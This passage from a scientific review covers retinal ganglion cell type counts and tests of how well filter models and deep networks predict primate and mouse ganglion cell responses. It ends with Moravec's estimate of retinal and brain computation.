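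| Macaque, with similar results in humans | Light responses (*Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina*) | 23–32 |

Recent counts of mouse ganglion cell types are close to each other, but the list may not be complete. Goetz and colleagues estimated that their 42 types include 89 percent of mouse ganglion cells. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues have since reconstructed more than 4,000 ganglion cells from electron microscope images of nearly one square millimeter of mouse retina (*Eyewire II*, 2026). They recognized almost all the well-known types but have not finished sorting the cells into types.

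In macaques, the counts by shape and by light response are harder to reconcile. The 19 shapes account for about 97 percent of the cells. If each missing type makes up 0.5 to 1.5 percent, like the rare types already known, the remaining 3 percent would contain two to six more, for a total of at most 25. A higher total would mean either that some shapes include more than one type or that some types in the recordings were split by mistake. The less familiar types in *Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* formed uniform mosaics, which is evidence against widespread splitting.

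### Why the totals differ

A count based on light responses misses any type that does not respond to the stimulus. Many mouse cells respond well to a small spot in the receptive field center but hardly at all when the whole screen changes. Goetz and colleagues also describe a cell that acts as an ON cell for small spots and an OFF cell for large ones, so an experimenter using only full-screen flashes would misclassify it. They used spots themselves, but still could not match one type known from electron microscopy to any cell they recorded. That type makes up 5.8 percent of mouse ganglion cells and forms a convincing mosaic.

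Earlier stimuli can make cells of one type respond differently enough to look like several types. Ströh and colleagues recorded from five neighboring patches of retina before slicing it for the microscope. The responses of starburst amacrine cells weakened from one patch to the next, then recovered after a longer pause, although the cells' shapes showed that they were all one type. Light aimed at one patch had probably already adapted its neighbors.

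Finding rare types also requires large samples. If a type makes up 1 percent of ganglion cells, a random sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none, and one or two examples would not be enough to establish a type. In *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina*, Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues (2023) profiled gene activity in about 185,000 cell nuclei from 18 human donors and found ten more types of ganglion cell than an earlier, smaller human dataset had shown.

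Some of the disagreement is only about how finely to divide cells into types. Goetz and colleagues found 34 types from responses to spots and reached 42 by separating cells that preferred different directions or orientations. Baden and colleagues left the four classic ON-OFF direction-selective types in two groups, so the two teams could report different totals even if they agreed about every cell.

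### Counting types and counting fibers

Some ganglion cell types are much more common than others. In the middle periphery of the macaque retina, Kim, Peterson and colleagues found that five of the 19 types make up about 80 percent of the ganglion cells: the ON and OFF midget cells, the ON and OFF parasol cells, and the small bistratified cell.

The common types make up an even larger share of ganglion cells in humans. According to Hahn and colleagues, more than 80 percent of human ganglion cells are midget cells. *Visual pathway origins*, a wiring map of a piece of human fovea, reports that 96 percent of the ganglion cells there contribute to only three major pathways. Kim, Packer and colleagues still distinguished 51 neuronal types among about 3,000 human foveal cells, though that total includes every class from photoreceptors to ganglion cells.

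Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, put the share of the rarer types much higher, at about a third of the fibers in the primate optic nerve. This figure cannot hold for humans if more than 80 percent of human ganglion cells are midget cells, because less than 20 percent would remain for all other types, including parasol cells. Differences between species may explain part of the gap. The sampling location also matters, because rare cells make up a larger share far from the fovea.

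Rare types have few cells because their fields are wide. The number of cells needed to cover the retina once is

N = (area of the retina) / (area of one cell's field).

A type with fields ten times as wide therefore needs only a hundredth as many cells to cover the whole scene, though more coarsely. In a human optic nerve with about 1.24 million fibers, a type that makes up 1 percent of the cells has about 12,000 fibers, enough for a low-resolution map of whatever it detects.

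If we estimate the retina's computing power by multiplying the work behind one typical fiber by the number of fibers, we will therefore mostly be measuring midget cells, even though rare cells perform most of the retina's different kinds of computation.

### Twelve types and 10,000 photographs

Kling and colleagues tested how much the signals of different ganglion cell types differ. They placed pieces of macaque retina from 8 to 16 millimeters outside the fovea on a grid of 512 electrodes and recorded from 936 cells of 12 types. They showed 10,000 grayscale photographs, each for 0.1 seconds, followed by 0.4 seconds of plain gray.

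The team measured each response's latency (the time until firing peaked) and duration (the time from the peak until firing fell to a quarter of that peak). One cell's responses form a cloud of points on a graph of latency against duration. The team compared two cells by measuring the distance from each point in one cell's cloud to the nearest points in the other's.

Cells of the same type usually had matching clouds. ON and OFF partners, such as the two kinds of parasol cell, differed slightly because OFF cells tended to respond sooner. The clouds of some rare types did not overlap at all. For example, even the slowest responses of an ON smooth monostratified cell peaked before the fastest responses of a broad thorny cell (both are named for their dendrites). In another pair, a rare OFF type's responses to the appearance of a photograph fell within the wider range of an ON parasol cell's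 responses.

Most of the rare types fired more briefly than parasol cells, and none fired for longer than midget cells. The latency of smooth monostratified cells hardly depended on the photograph, so their spikes could signal to the brain when something appeared.

Differences in timing do not prove that the cells send different information. If one cell copied another's response exactly, but 50 milliseconds later, their clouds might never overlap, yet the copy would add no information about the photograph. Latency and duration also don't show which photographs made a cell fire, and still photographs can't show how cells respond to moving objects.

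*Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* gives better evidence that the content differs. Many of the less familiar macaque types had receptive fields without the usual center and surround. Some had irregular shapes and color sensitivities that researchers had not reported in any species. If these types only filtered the scene at other scales, their fields should have been larger or smaller versions of the usual pattern.

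### Which computations primates have

Evolution has changed ganglion cells more than the bipolar cells that send them signals. Hahn and colleagues compared gene expression in the retinas of 17 vertebrate species and found 14 groups of bipolar cell that nearly all the mammals share, while ganglion cells varied much more between species. Ganglion cells in different mammals therefore probably combine similar subunits, but a type discovered in mice may have no close human counterpart.

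Related cells can also do different jobs in different species. Hahn and colleagues identified the mouse relatives of midget cells, which researchers had thought only primates had. The mouse cells have large receptive fields and make up only about 2 percent of the animal's ganglion cells, so they cannot provide the fine detail that primate midget cells do.

The table shows in which species researchers have found the computations described so far. "Unknown" means there is a lack of evidence about ganglion cells in that species, so the computation may or may not be present.

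| Computation | Other animals | Monkeys | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing of rectified subunits | Salamander, guinea pig, cat, mouse | Yes | Probable, from matching cell types |
| Direction selectivity | Rabbit, mouse | Yes | Candidate cells |
| Object-motion sensitivity | Salamander, rabbit, mouse | No examples as of 2024 | Unknown |
| Strong preference for approaching objects | Frog, mouse | Unsettled | Unknown |
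| Motion anticipation | Salamander, goldfish, rabbit, mouse | Signals that could help predict an object's path | Unknown |
| Omitted-stimulus response | Salamander, bullfrog, mouse | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changed responses after the image jumps or sweeps | Salamander, mouse | Yes | Unknown, though perception changes in a similar way |

The last computation differs between primate cell types. Krueppel and colleagues (2023) shifted images as a saccade would and found that OFF parasol cells and another type, Large OFF cells, were sensitive to whether the image changed across the shift, but ON cells were not. The ON cells' responses could be explained by how they react to simple steps in brightness, while explaining the OFF cells' responses seemed to require an additional interaction.

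The search for direction-selective cells shows why failing to find a cell type in primates may be weak evidence that it is absent. Researchers looked for these cells in primate retinas for decades without success, and many concluded that the visual cortex computes direction instead. Kim, Peterson and colleagues then used their tracer to target a rare macaque cell whose dendrites spread at two depths, like those of the rabbit's ON-OFF direction-selective cells. The 26 cells they tested averaged 0.82 on an index where 0 means no preferred direction and values near 1 mean a strong preference.

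These cells form a single mosaic and make up about 1.5 percent of macaque ganglion cells in the periphery. In other mammals, four such types together make up about 12 percent. A randomly placed electrode is therefore much less likely to record from one in a macaque retina than in the retinas of those mammals.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina*, found the other main class by searching macaque gene-expression data for a ganglion cell with the receptors that its circuit uses in other mammals. They then identified proteins that distinguish it from other cells. The 16 cells they recorded had a median directional tuning of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for 140 other ganglion cells nearby. The 16 cells responded best to motion at about one degree per second, as in other mammals. A drug that blocks GABA receptors removed the direction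 preference in all six cells tested, which is consistent with the preference depending on inhibition from starburst amacrine cells.

Wang and colleagues counted about 31 of these cells per square millimeter, each with dendrites covering about 0.12 square millimeters. The coverage factor is therefore

31 × 0.12 = 3.7.

This overlap suggests several types, perhaps the three that other mammals have. The team recorded too few cells to check whether they prefer different directions.

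The macaque's two direction-selective classes together make up about 4 percent of its ganglion cells. In Baden and colleagues' mouse sample, 35 percent of ganglion cells showed direction selectivity, although nearly a third of those were outside the main direction-selective groups. Even allowing for differences in method, much less of the optic nerve's capacity seems to be used for signaling direction of motion in primates than in mice.

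In two human retinas, the protein that marks the macaque's ON cells appeared in 0.88 percent of ganglion cells, only about a third of the 2.5 percent found in macaques. Wang and colleagues did not record from these human cells, so they are only candidate direction detectors.

Much of what researchers believe about human ganglion cells is based on studies of macaques. Dacey (2004) argued that the fine anatomy of the two species' retinas is so similar that their circuits and responses must also match. This argument is persuasive for midget and parasol cells, which anatomists can compare in detail, but weaker for rare types whose human counterparts are uncertain.

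Direct recordings from human retinas are scarce. Reinhard and Münch (2021), in *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from 342 ganglion cells in donated retinas. The cells varied widely in contrast sensitivity, preferred speed, the stripe widths and flicker rates they signaled, and whether they responded to brightening or dimming. *Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* also reports similar variety in human and macaque retinas. These findings make it unlikely that human ganglion cells are all one kind of filter in different sizes. They do not show that humans have object-motion cells or motion anticipation, because a cell can prefer a certain speed without being an object-motion cell or anticipating motion.

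### One efficient image or many separate features

There are two main explanations for why the retina has so many types of ganglion cell. One is efficient coding, which predicts that ganglion cells send little redundant information. The other is that each type extracts a feature needed for some behavior.

Efficient coding may explain more cell types than the one ON type and one OFF type that Meister attributes to it. If fine detail and rapid change both take a lot of resources to send, it could be efficient to have some cells with small receptive fields that respond slowly and others with large ones that respond quickly, much like midget and parasol cells. Efficient coding has more difficulty explaining cells that respond to motion regardless of the pattern, because they discard most of the information in the image.

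Ganglion cell responses during natural eye movements are also hard to reconcile with efficient coding, which predicts that the retina removes correlations between the cells' firing. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, recorded from marmoset retinas while moving photographs along the paths of real marmoset gaze. The gaze shifts could make ganglion cells fire together, both within a type and across types.

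Some repetition can still be efficient if the cells are noisy. If each cell misses an event one time in ten, two cells that carry the same signal and fail independently will both miss it one time in a hundred. The marmoset result is therefore evidence against a version of efficient coding that only removes repetition, but not necessarily against one that allows for noise.

The destinations of ganglion cell axons support the feature account. Dacey listed seven main targets of the primate retina in the thalamus and midbrain. These have more than twenty subdivisions, about as many as there are known types of ganglion cell. In some cases the link to behavior is clear. For example, ON direction-selective cells help to steady the eyes in other mammals.

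But most types are not dedicated to a single behavior. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports that about 90 percent of mouse ganglion cells send axons to the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives nearly the full range of response types. The macaque's ON-OFF direction-selective cells also connect to more than one area, since tracer injected into either the thalamus or the superior colliculus labels them. Brain areas probably combine signals from several types, as a mouse's brain must do to recognize an approaching predator.

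The two explanations may apply to different cells. Midget cells in the fovea preserve fine detail, so most fibers in the human optic nerve could plausibly serve to transmit the image efficiently. A direction-selective cell with a field hundreds of micrometers wide adds little detail to that image, so its value must lie in how the brain can use the direction it signals.

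## How well filter models predict real ganglion cells

A single filter cannot detect an object moving against its background, but this computation may rarely be needed. If ganglion cells behave like LN models most of the time, the textbook picture is still a good approximation. To test this, researchers fit a model to part of a recording and check how well it predicts the rest.

### Scoring a model

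A ganglion cell's response to the same image varies randomly from one showing to the next. A model that uses only the image can't predict this variation, so researchers show the test images many times and average the responses. They then usually calculate the correlation r between the average response and the model's prediction. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. Its square is the fraction of the variance in the average response that the model explains when its prediction is scaled to fit best.

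Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In a study of mice, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, corrected for the remaining noise with

r_norm = Cov(y, p) / √(Var(p) · SP).

Here y is the cell's average response to each image, p is the prediction, and SP is the signal power, the part of the variance that repeats from trial to trial. With N trials, and R_n for the responses on trial n,

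SP = [Var(R_1 + … + R_N) − (Var(R_1) + … + Var(R_N))] / (N(N − 1)).

The formula works because repeatable responses reinforce each other when trials are added, while independent noise does not. The square of r_norm is the fraction of explainable variance that the model explains.

Suppose a cell sees four images twice and fires these numbers of spikes:

| Image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Average | Prediction |
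|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Each trial has a variance of 10, and the sum of the two trials has a variance of 36, so SP = (36 − 20)/2 = 8. The average response has a variance of 9, of which 8 is signal and 1 is noise. The covariance of the average response and the prediction is 6, and the prediction's variance is 8. The ordinary correlation is therefore 6/√(9 × 8) = 0.71, and the corrected correlation is 6/√(8 × 8) = 0.75. The model explains 50 percent of the variance in the average response and 56 percent of the explainable variance.

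Many papers report the ordinary correlation and, separately, the correlation c between the averages of two halves of the trials. If the halves are equally noisy, the repeatable share of the overall average's variance is 2c/(1 + c). In the example, c is 0.8, so the share is 1.6/1.8 = 0.89, or 8/9 as before.

The correction doesn't work for very noisy cells. Karamanlis and Gollisch dropped cells whose responses were unreliable or drifted during the recording, which left 900 of 1,209. Other teams screen their cells too, so published scores come mostly from reliable cells.

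A model can also score highly and still miss something important. Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers who traced the object-motion circuit, gave an example in *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), notes compiled by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If a model misses a tiger hiding in the bushes, the correlation may hardly change. Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes per second in 500 of 1,000 moments and is silent in the rest, so the variance of its firing rate is 100. A model predicts every moment correctly except the one when the cell responds to the tiger, for which it predicts silence. The mean squared error is 20²/1,000 = 0.4, so the model still explains 99.6 percent of the variance.

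### White noise

The usual test stimulus is white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which each square is randomly light or dark. Researchers get a good estimate of a cell's filter by averaging the frames that came just before its spikes. In 2016 a team fitted a model similar to the LN model, which also begins with linear filtering, to ON and OFF parasol cells from macaques. The model accurately reproduced the cells' responses to white noise.

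Virgili and Marre note that filter models work best when the light is uniform across space, or for particular cell types. Uniform light hides the effect of subunits.

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used squares only 30 micrometers wide. They fitted LN models to 172 cells from two marmoset retinas and predicted each cell's firing in steps of 1/85 of a second. The average correlation was 0.74 for OFF midget cells, 0.69 for OFF parasol cells and 0.62 for ON parasol cells. It was only 0.34 for a mixed group of cells with large receptive fields, which the team called Large OFF cells.

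The two halves of the trials correlated at 0.77 on average, so about 87 percent of the variance was repeatable. By that rough figure, the LN model explained 0.74²/0.87, or 63 percent, of the repeatable variance in OFF midget cells and 44 percent in ON parasol cells. The same calculation gives 13 percent for Large OFF cells, probably an underestimate because their responses were the least reliable. The LN model left at least a third of the repeatable variance unexplained, even with the stimulus for which it is best known.

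### Flashed photographs

Photographs have less fine detail than a checkerboard, so nonlinear summing might not matter outside the laboratory. Turner and Rieke (2016) tested this in macaque parasol cells without having to fit a model first (*Synaptic rectification controls nonlinear spatial integration of natural visual inputs*).

For each image, they calculated the average brightness in the receptive field center, giving each point its weight in the filter. They then showed a plain disc of that brightness. An LN cell must respond equally to the image and the disc, whatever the shape of its output curve. To measure the difference, they used the index

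(image − disc) / (image + disc),

where each term is a spike count. In films that moved photographs along recorded human eye movements, the median index was 0 for On parasol cells and 0.12 for Off parasol cells. A cell that fires 14 spikes to the image and 11 to the disc has an index of 0.12. The median conceals a wide range, since many images drew equal responses from Off cells and some drew very different ones.

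Turner and Rieke then flashed still patches of photographs and compared two models of the Off cells. Both used the measured size of the receptive field center, subunits a sixth as wide, and the measured curve relating contrast to excitatory input. The LN model, which applied the curve after summing the subunits, explained 57 percent of the variance in the spike counts of 13 cells. The subunit model, which applied it before summing, explained 82 percent, leaving less than half as much variance unexplained.

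The On cells respond to reversing gratings at both reversals, just as Off cells do, yet their spikes did not show nonlinear summing of natural images. Contrast strength explains part of this. Excitation to Off cells is sharply rectified even at low contrast, while excitation to On cells is nearly linear until the contrast is high. If two regions differ from the background by +0.2 and −0.2, their inputs therefore nearly cancel in an On cell but not in an Off cell. The On cells' excitatory input still showed some nonlinear summing of natural images, so inhibition or the cells' own properties probably remove it before the cells spike.

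These results come from bright light and an image confined to the receptive field center. In dimmer light, nonlinear summing affected the Off cells less. Virgili and Marre add that, in later experiments with the same method, light in the surround changed how the center summed its input.

Mouse ganglion cells vary more widely. Karamanlis and Gollisch flashed up to 300 photographs ten times each, for 200 milliseconds at a time. Their LN model allowed a U-shaped output curve, so it could represent cells that respond to both brightening and dimming. It predicted some cells' responses well and others' very poorly. To find out why, they paired photographs for which the model predicted nearly the same response and checked whether the one with more contrast inside the receptive field produced more spikes. A cell that shows this sensitivity to contrast directly violates the LN model, and they linked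 the model's failures to nonlinear summation in the receptive field center.

### Natural movies

In the 2016 macaque experiments, the researchers also showed photographs that moved as they would during saccades and small drifts of the eye. The model fitted to white noise did not predict these responses. Neither fitting it to the natural stimuli themselves nor adding fixed curves before and after the filter solved the problem. The model therefore needed something other than better weights, such as nonlinear summing across space or a gain that changes with recent input.

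Vystrčilová and colleagues got a more favorable result with marmosets. They showed a film shifted to simulate marmoset eye movements. LN models fitted to the film did about as well as those fitted to noise, or better.

| Marmoset cells | Number | Correlation, white noise | Correlation, movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
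| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The score for ON parasol cells corresponds to roughly 79 percent of explainable variance. But a film contains large changes in local brightness, which are easy to predict and make up much of the variance. Vystrčilová and colleagues warn that the higher scores don't necessarily mean the model captures more of the cells' computation. The macaque and marmoset experiments also differed in species, film and model, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the cells differ.

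A model can score well on ON parasol cells and still miss how they fire together. Karamanlis and colleagues showed films to marmoset retinas and compared moments that had similar brightness but different amounts of contrast inside the receptive fields. High contrast made neighboring ON parasol cells fire more and in closer synchrony. LN models fitted to the cells did not reproduce this increase in correlation. The brain could use such joint firing to distinguish an edge or texture from a change in brightness.

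The team also measured how much information neighboring cells share. If two cells each carry 1 bit about the film and together carry 1.8 bits, their fractional redundancy is 0.2. Some ON parasol pairs exceeded 0.2, while OFF midget pairs had little or no redundancy. Noise is unlikely to explain the redundancy, since ON parasol cells were both the most correlated and the most reliable. Mouse cells also showed high correlation and high reliability.

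### Adding contrast to the filter

If the LN model fails mainly because it ignores contrast inside the receptive field, supplying that contrast should improve it. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, tried this on the same marmoset recordings. Their model first applies the cell's temporal filter to every pixel, giving values h_i. With u_i for the weight of pixel i in the receptive field, it then calculates an average and a spread:

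I = Σ u_i·h_i / Σ u_i

C = √( Σ u_i·(h_i − I)² / Σ u_i )

The firing rate is r = N(I + w·C), where w measures how much the cell depends on contrast. If w is 0, this is an LN model.

If four equally weighted pixels are all 0, I and C are both 0. If they are +1, −1, +1 and −1, I is still 0 but C is 1. With w = 0.5, the sum passed to N rises from 0 to 0.5, so the cell can respond to a grating that an LN model would miss.

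| Marmoset cells | Gain in correlation over the LN model, white noise | Gain, movie |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 9% | 0% |
| OFF parasol | 8% | 5% |
| ON parasol | 17% | 6% |
| Large OFF | 41% | 32% |

Each gain is the average, across cells, of the ratio between the two models' scores. For OFF parasol cells on white noise, that average combines a gain of 16 percent in one retina with 2 percent in the other. Sridhar and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference, so a cell type's score is uncertain when it comes from only two retinas.

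Contrast improved predictions less for the movie because the movie has little fine detail. A small receptive field, like that of an OFF midget cell, often covers a patch of nearly uniform brightness, so even though the cell may sum nonlinearly, this seldom affects its response. Large receptive fields are more likely to include an edge, and predictions improved most for cells with large fields.

The contrast model also predicted responses to white noise better than a subunit model did for most cells, but this doesn't show that the retina measures contrast rather than using subunits. The subunit model had many more parameters to estimate from the same recording, and for parasol cells its accuracy came closer to the contrast model's when more spikes were available for fitting. Other ways of finding subunits might also have done better. The contrast model itself gives indirect evidence for subunits.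 Its predictions were best when the team blurred the checkerboard by about 40 to 50 micrometers before calculating C, apparently because finer detail cancels inside a subunit. That blur is close to the width of the dendritic trees of monkey bipolar cells.

A single number for contrast still discards a lot of spatial information. In the example, C stays at 1 if the light and dark pixels are swapped, or if equally weighted pixels are rearranged in any other way. The model also omits the surround.

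### Filters that change with the scene

A fitted filter is more useful if it also works for stimuli it wasn't fitted to. Vystrčilová and colleagues kept the spatial filter fitted to one stimulus and refitted only the timing and the output curve to a second. They compared the result with a model fitted entirely to the second stimulus.

| Marmoset cells | Drop in correlation on white noise, using the movie's filter | Drop on the movie, using the noise filter |
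|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Every group lost accuracy in both directions. The losses on the movie were small, but coarse changes in brightness dominate the score and the filters differed more in fine detail, so the score understates how much the filters differed. With the movie, all four groups had stronger surrounds, and OFF midget cells also had larger centers.

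Vystrčilová and colleagues interpret these changes as adaptation to the stimulus. Efficient coding predicts a stronger surround for natural scenes, but these surrounds removed very little of the correlation between neighboring points. The filters of ON parasol cells evened out the movie's mix of coarse and fine detail by at most 10 percent, compared with 88 percent for artificial filters designed to do this. The effect was negligible in the other groups.

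The filters could also differ without adaptation, because an LN model only approximates a nonlinear cell and the best approximation depends on the range of the stimuli. For example, the fixed curve r = s² rises by 1 as s goes from 0 to 1 and by 3 as s goes from 1 to 2, so a straight line fitted to each range has a different slope. A movie may also pin down a filter less precisely than noise does. Vystrčilová and colleagues argue that this imprecision is not the full explanation, because the noise filters lacked the surround that ganglion cells are known to have. Separating adaptation from approximation would require inserting the same short test stimulus into both the noise and the movie, which was not done in these recordings. In either case, a filter measured with noise does not fully describe the cell in a natural scene.

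Some of the change begins in the cones. Raval and colleagues fitted LN models to macaque horizontal cells at three light levels spanning a tenfold range. In brighter light, the fitted filters became faster and the responses to a given change in light became smaller. Nearly all of these differences disappeared when the team put an existing cone model before the LN model, without adjusting the cone model's parameters to fit the new recordings. A filter that seems to change with light level can therefore be constant, with the apparent change coming from adaptation in the cones.

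They then tested light whose average brightness and contrast changed every half second to a second. A model with adapting cones and a nonlinear cone synapse explained over 90 percent of the variance in each of 13 horizontal cells, much more than a linear model did. For natural movies it explained 80 to 90 percent, and the adapting cones accounted for most of the improvement over the linear model. These scores are for the voltage of an interneuron one synapse from the cones, so they can't be compared directly with those for a ganglion cell's spikes.

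But the effects do reach the ganglion cells. Raval and colleagues showed a disc with one dark half and one bright half, added random spots of light, and measured which spots changed the response. The receptive field shifted toward the dark half, where the cones are more sensitive. Most of the shift disappeared when they made the spots weaker on the dark side and stronger on the bright side to offset the cones' adaptation. So two images with the same average brightness can change how a ganglion cell filters the next image in different ways.

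The surround has a similar nonlinearity. Horizontal cells respond to gratings whose bright and dark bars have equal contrast, but they stopped responding when the dark bars had only about 40 percent of the contrast of the bright ones, as if dimming counted 2.5 times as much as brightening. Gratings with this same ratio had little or no effect when shown in the surround of On parasol cells. The surround's inhibition is therefore not the plain average of surrounding light that a textbook filter subtracts.

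### Which cells one filter fits

Midget cells come closest to the textbook picture. For OFF midget cells in marmosets, adding contrast to the model did not improve predictions of responses to a movie. Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard (2026) simulate human ON midget cells with linear filters in *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell*, and describe this as a useful approximation at modest contrast. However, the correlation of 0.73 for marmoset OFF midget cells leaves roughly 40 percent of the explainable variance unaccounted for, and other experiments have found clear nonlinear summing in midget cells of the peripheral macaque retina.

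A single filter predicts a macaque On parasol cell's spikes fairly well for natural images in the center of its receptive field, but it does poorly for Off parasol cells. In marmosets, Sridhar and colleagues found instead that On parasol cells are more nonlinear than Off parasol cells. The two species' lineages separated about 43 million years ago, so their cells may really differ. How nonlinear a parasol cell is also depends on the scene, the light level and activity in the surround, so it can't be classed as linear or nonlinear for all conditions.

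A single filter poorly predicts the responses of the marmoset's Large OFF cells and many mouse cells. These tests leave out most of the rarer primate types. The marmoset studies evaluated only four groups, three of them among the most common types. An average over recorded cells therefore mostly reflects midget and parasol cells and gives little information about the types that detect direction or have irregular receptive fields. If midget cells supply most of the fibers in the human optic nerve, a filter could be a fair first approximation for most fibers but a poor one for most cell types.

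### Deep networks as a yardstick

Deep networks indicate how much of the response a more flexible model can capture. Baccus reported in January 2020 that the correlation between his group's three-layer network's predictions and the retina's responses to natural scenes was 85 to 90 percent of the correlation between the retina's responses on different trials.

That score is high, but it is a ratio of correlations, not a percentage of explainable variance. If single trials correlate at 0.80, a network at 90 percent of that level has a correlation of 0.72 with a single trial and explains 0.72²/0.80, or 65 percent, of the explainable variance. If the cell responded identically every time, a network with the same score would explain 81 percent. When responses vary between trials, a perfect model would score above 100 percent, because its predictions have no noise, whereas both of the trials being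 compared do.

Baccus also said that the group had shown the network little dim light and few rapid changes between bright and dim light, and had not checked whether it reproduced the correlations between cells. Virgili and Marre wrote in 2025 that such networks were the most successful models of responses to natural scenes, but that their accuracy often drops on stimuli unlike those used to fit them. They attribute the drop partly to the lack of adaptation in most networks, whose weights normally stay fixed after training.

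### How complete is the understanding?

Experts looking at similar evidence have disagreed about how well the retina is understood. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister called the retina's computations fairly well understood, said the core framework was in place, and estimated that current models explained about 80 percent of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Four months later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020), Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist developing an artificial retina, was more cautious. He said researchers were "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code correctly, though he also called them somewhat close. Baccus, interviewed the day before Chichilnisky, thought full models of responses to natural scenes were in sight.

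Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Meister asked whether simple model neurons, connected in the right way, can account for most of what the retina does. Chichilnisky asked whether a model can replicate every spike in every condition. A model that explains 80 percent of the variance supports Meister's view but doesn't meet Chichilnisky's standard. Still, neither thought that a model must include every ion channel, and Chichilnisky did expect an adequate model to be possible, perhaps at first as a network that nobody fully understands.

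Virgili and Marre apply a third standard, which is whether a model reveals what the cell computes and how. They accept that networks predict many responses well, but hold that understanding of natural scenes is still limited because a good prediction need not meet this standard. With an LN model, one can see from the filter which changes in the image will have no effect. One can't see this so easily from a deep network, and they think some cells may have no short description that covers all natural scenes. They propose studying cells during particular tasks, such as a mouse hunting a cricket, where the range of images is narrower and it is clearer which errors matter.

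Work since the 2019 and 2020 remarks has addressed some of the gaps. Recordings now suggest more types of ganglion cell than the 20 or so that Chichilnisky counted in humans. Chichilnisky also named correlations between cells as an obstacle. Karamanlis and colleagues found that the correlations while their films played came mostly from the cells' shared responses to the image, with little from shared random noise. An accurate model of each cell should therefore reproduce most of the correlations, at least in bright light. Meister said that most adaptation to light takes place in the photoreceptors and that a simple model can capture much of it. The results of Raval and colleagues support this, though only over a tenfold range of light levels.

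Chichilnisky's concern about the range of possible stimuli has held up best. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he doubted that even this was enough. The marmoset results of 2026 show that even an ordinary change of stimulus, from a checkerboard to a film, makes a fitted spatial filter less accurate. This counts against the LN model more than against Meister's framework, which allows for subunits and amacrine cells. But because that framework can fit almost any response, its success on one set of films is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. A stronger test would hold a model of one cell fixed and test it in starlight, in sunlight and during sudden changes between them.

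It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be. Chichilnisky pointed out that researchers often can't tell whether a model's remaining error would affect what a person sees. In principle, they could find out by asking the user of an artificial retina whether a better model improved their sight. According to Meister, the devices available in 2019 could not be used for this test, because each electrode stimulated many nerve fibers at once and nobody knew in advance which cell types it would reach.

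## What it costs to do the retina's job, and how that scales to a brain

An artificial retina needs a processor as well as electrodes. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that large neural networks are hard to use in such a device because they need complex, power-hungry hardware. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to ask how many operations per second the retina's job takes. More speculatively, if we know how many it takes to imitate one well-understood piece of nervous tissue, we can scale that number up by size to estimate the figure for a whole brain.

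Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the best-known calculation of this kind. It has four premises:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibers, and each one reports an edge or a motion in its own patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection.
3. Ten detections per second on each fiber are enough.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

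The first three give the cost of a retina:

10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The fourth turns this into 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for a brain.

Moravec reached this figure in stages, which he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹². In the mid-1980s he instead scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he kept his retina figure at 10⁹ but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

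Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain assumes efficient programs that do the job of a large group of neurons at once. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His essay *ripples and puddles* adds that representing every neuron separately would take more computing power, "maybe a lot."

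The number also doesn't show how to write the programs. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on computers a billion times as powerful. He thought existing computers might be fast enough with the right programs. Chichilnisky also considers software the hard part.

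### Testing the cost of a retina

Many fibers carry something other than an edge or a simple motion, as the circuits for object motion and approaching objects show. But a costly signal raises the total only in proportion to the number of fibers that carry it. More than 80 percent of human ganglion cells are midget cells, which come closest to single filters. If each of the remaining 20 percent costs ten times as much to model, the average cost per fiber is

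0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times that of a midget cell.

The rarer cells would each have to use about 500 times as much computation as a midget cell to raise the average 100-fold. The first premise describes the retina incorrectly, but the resulting error in the total may be modest.

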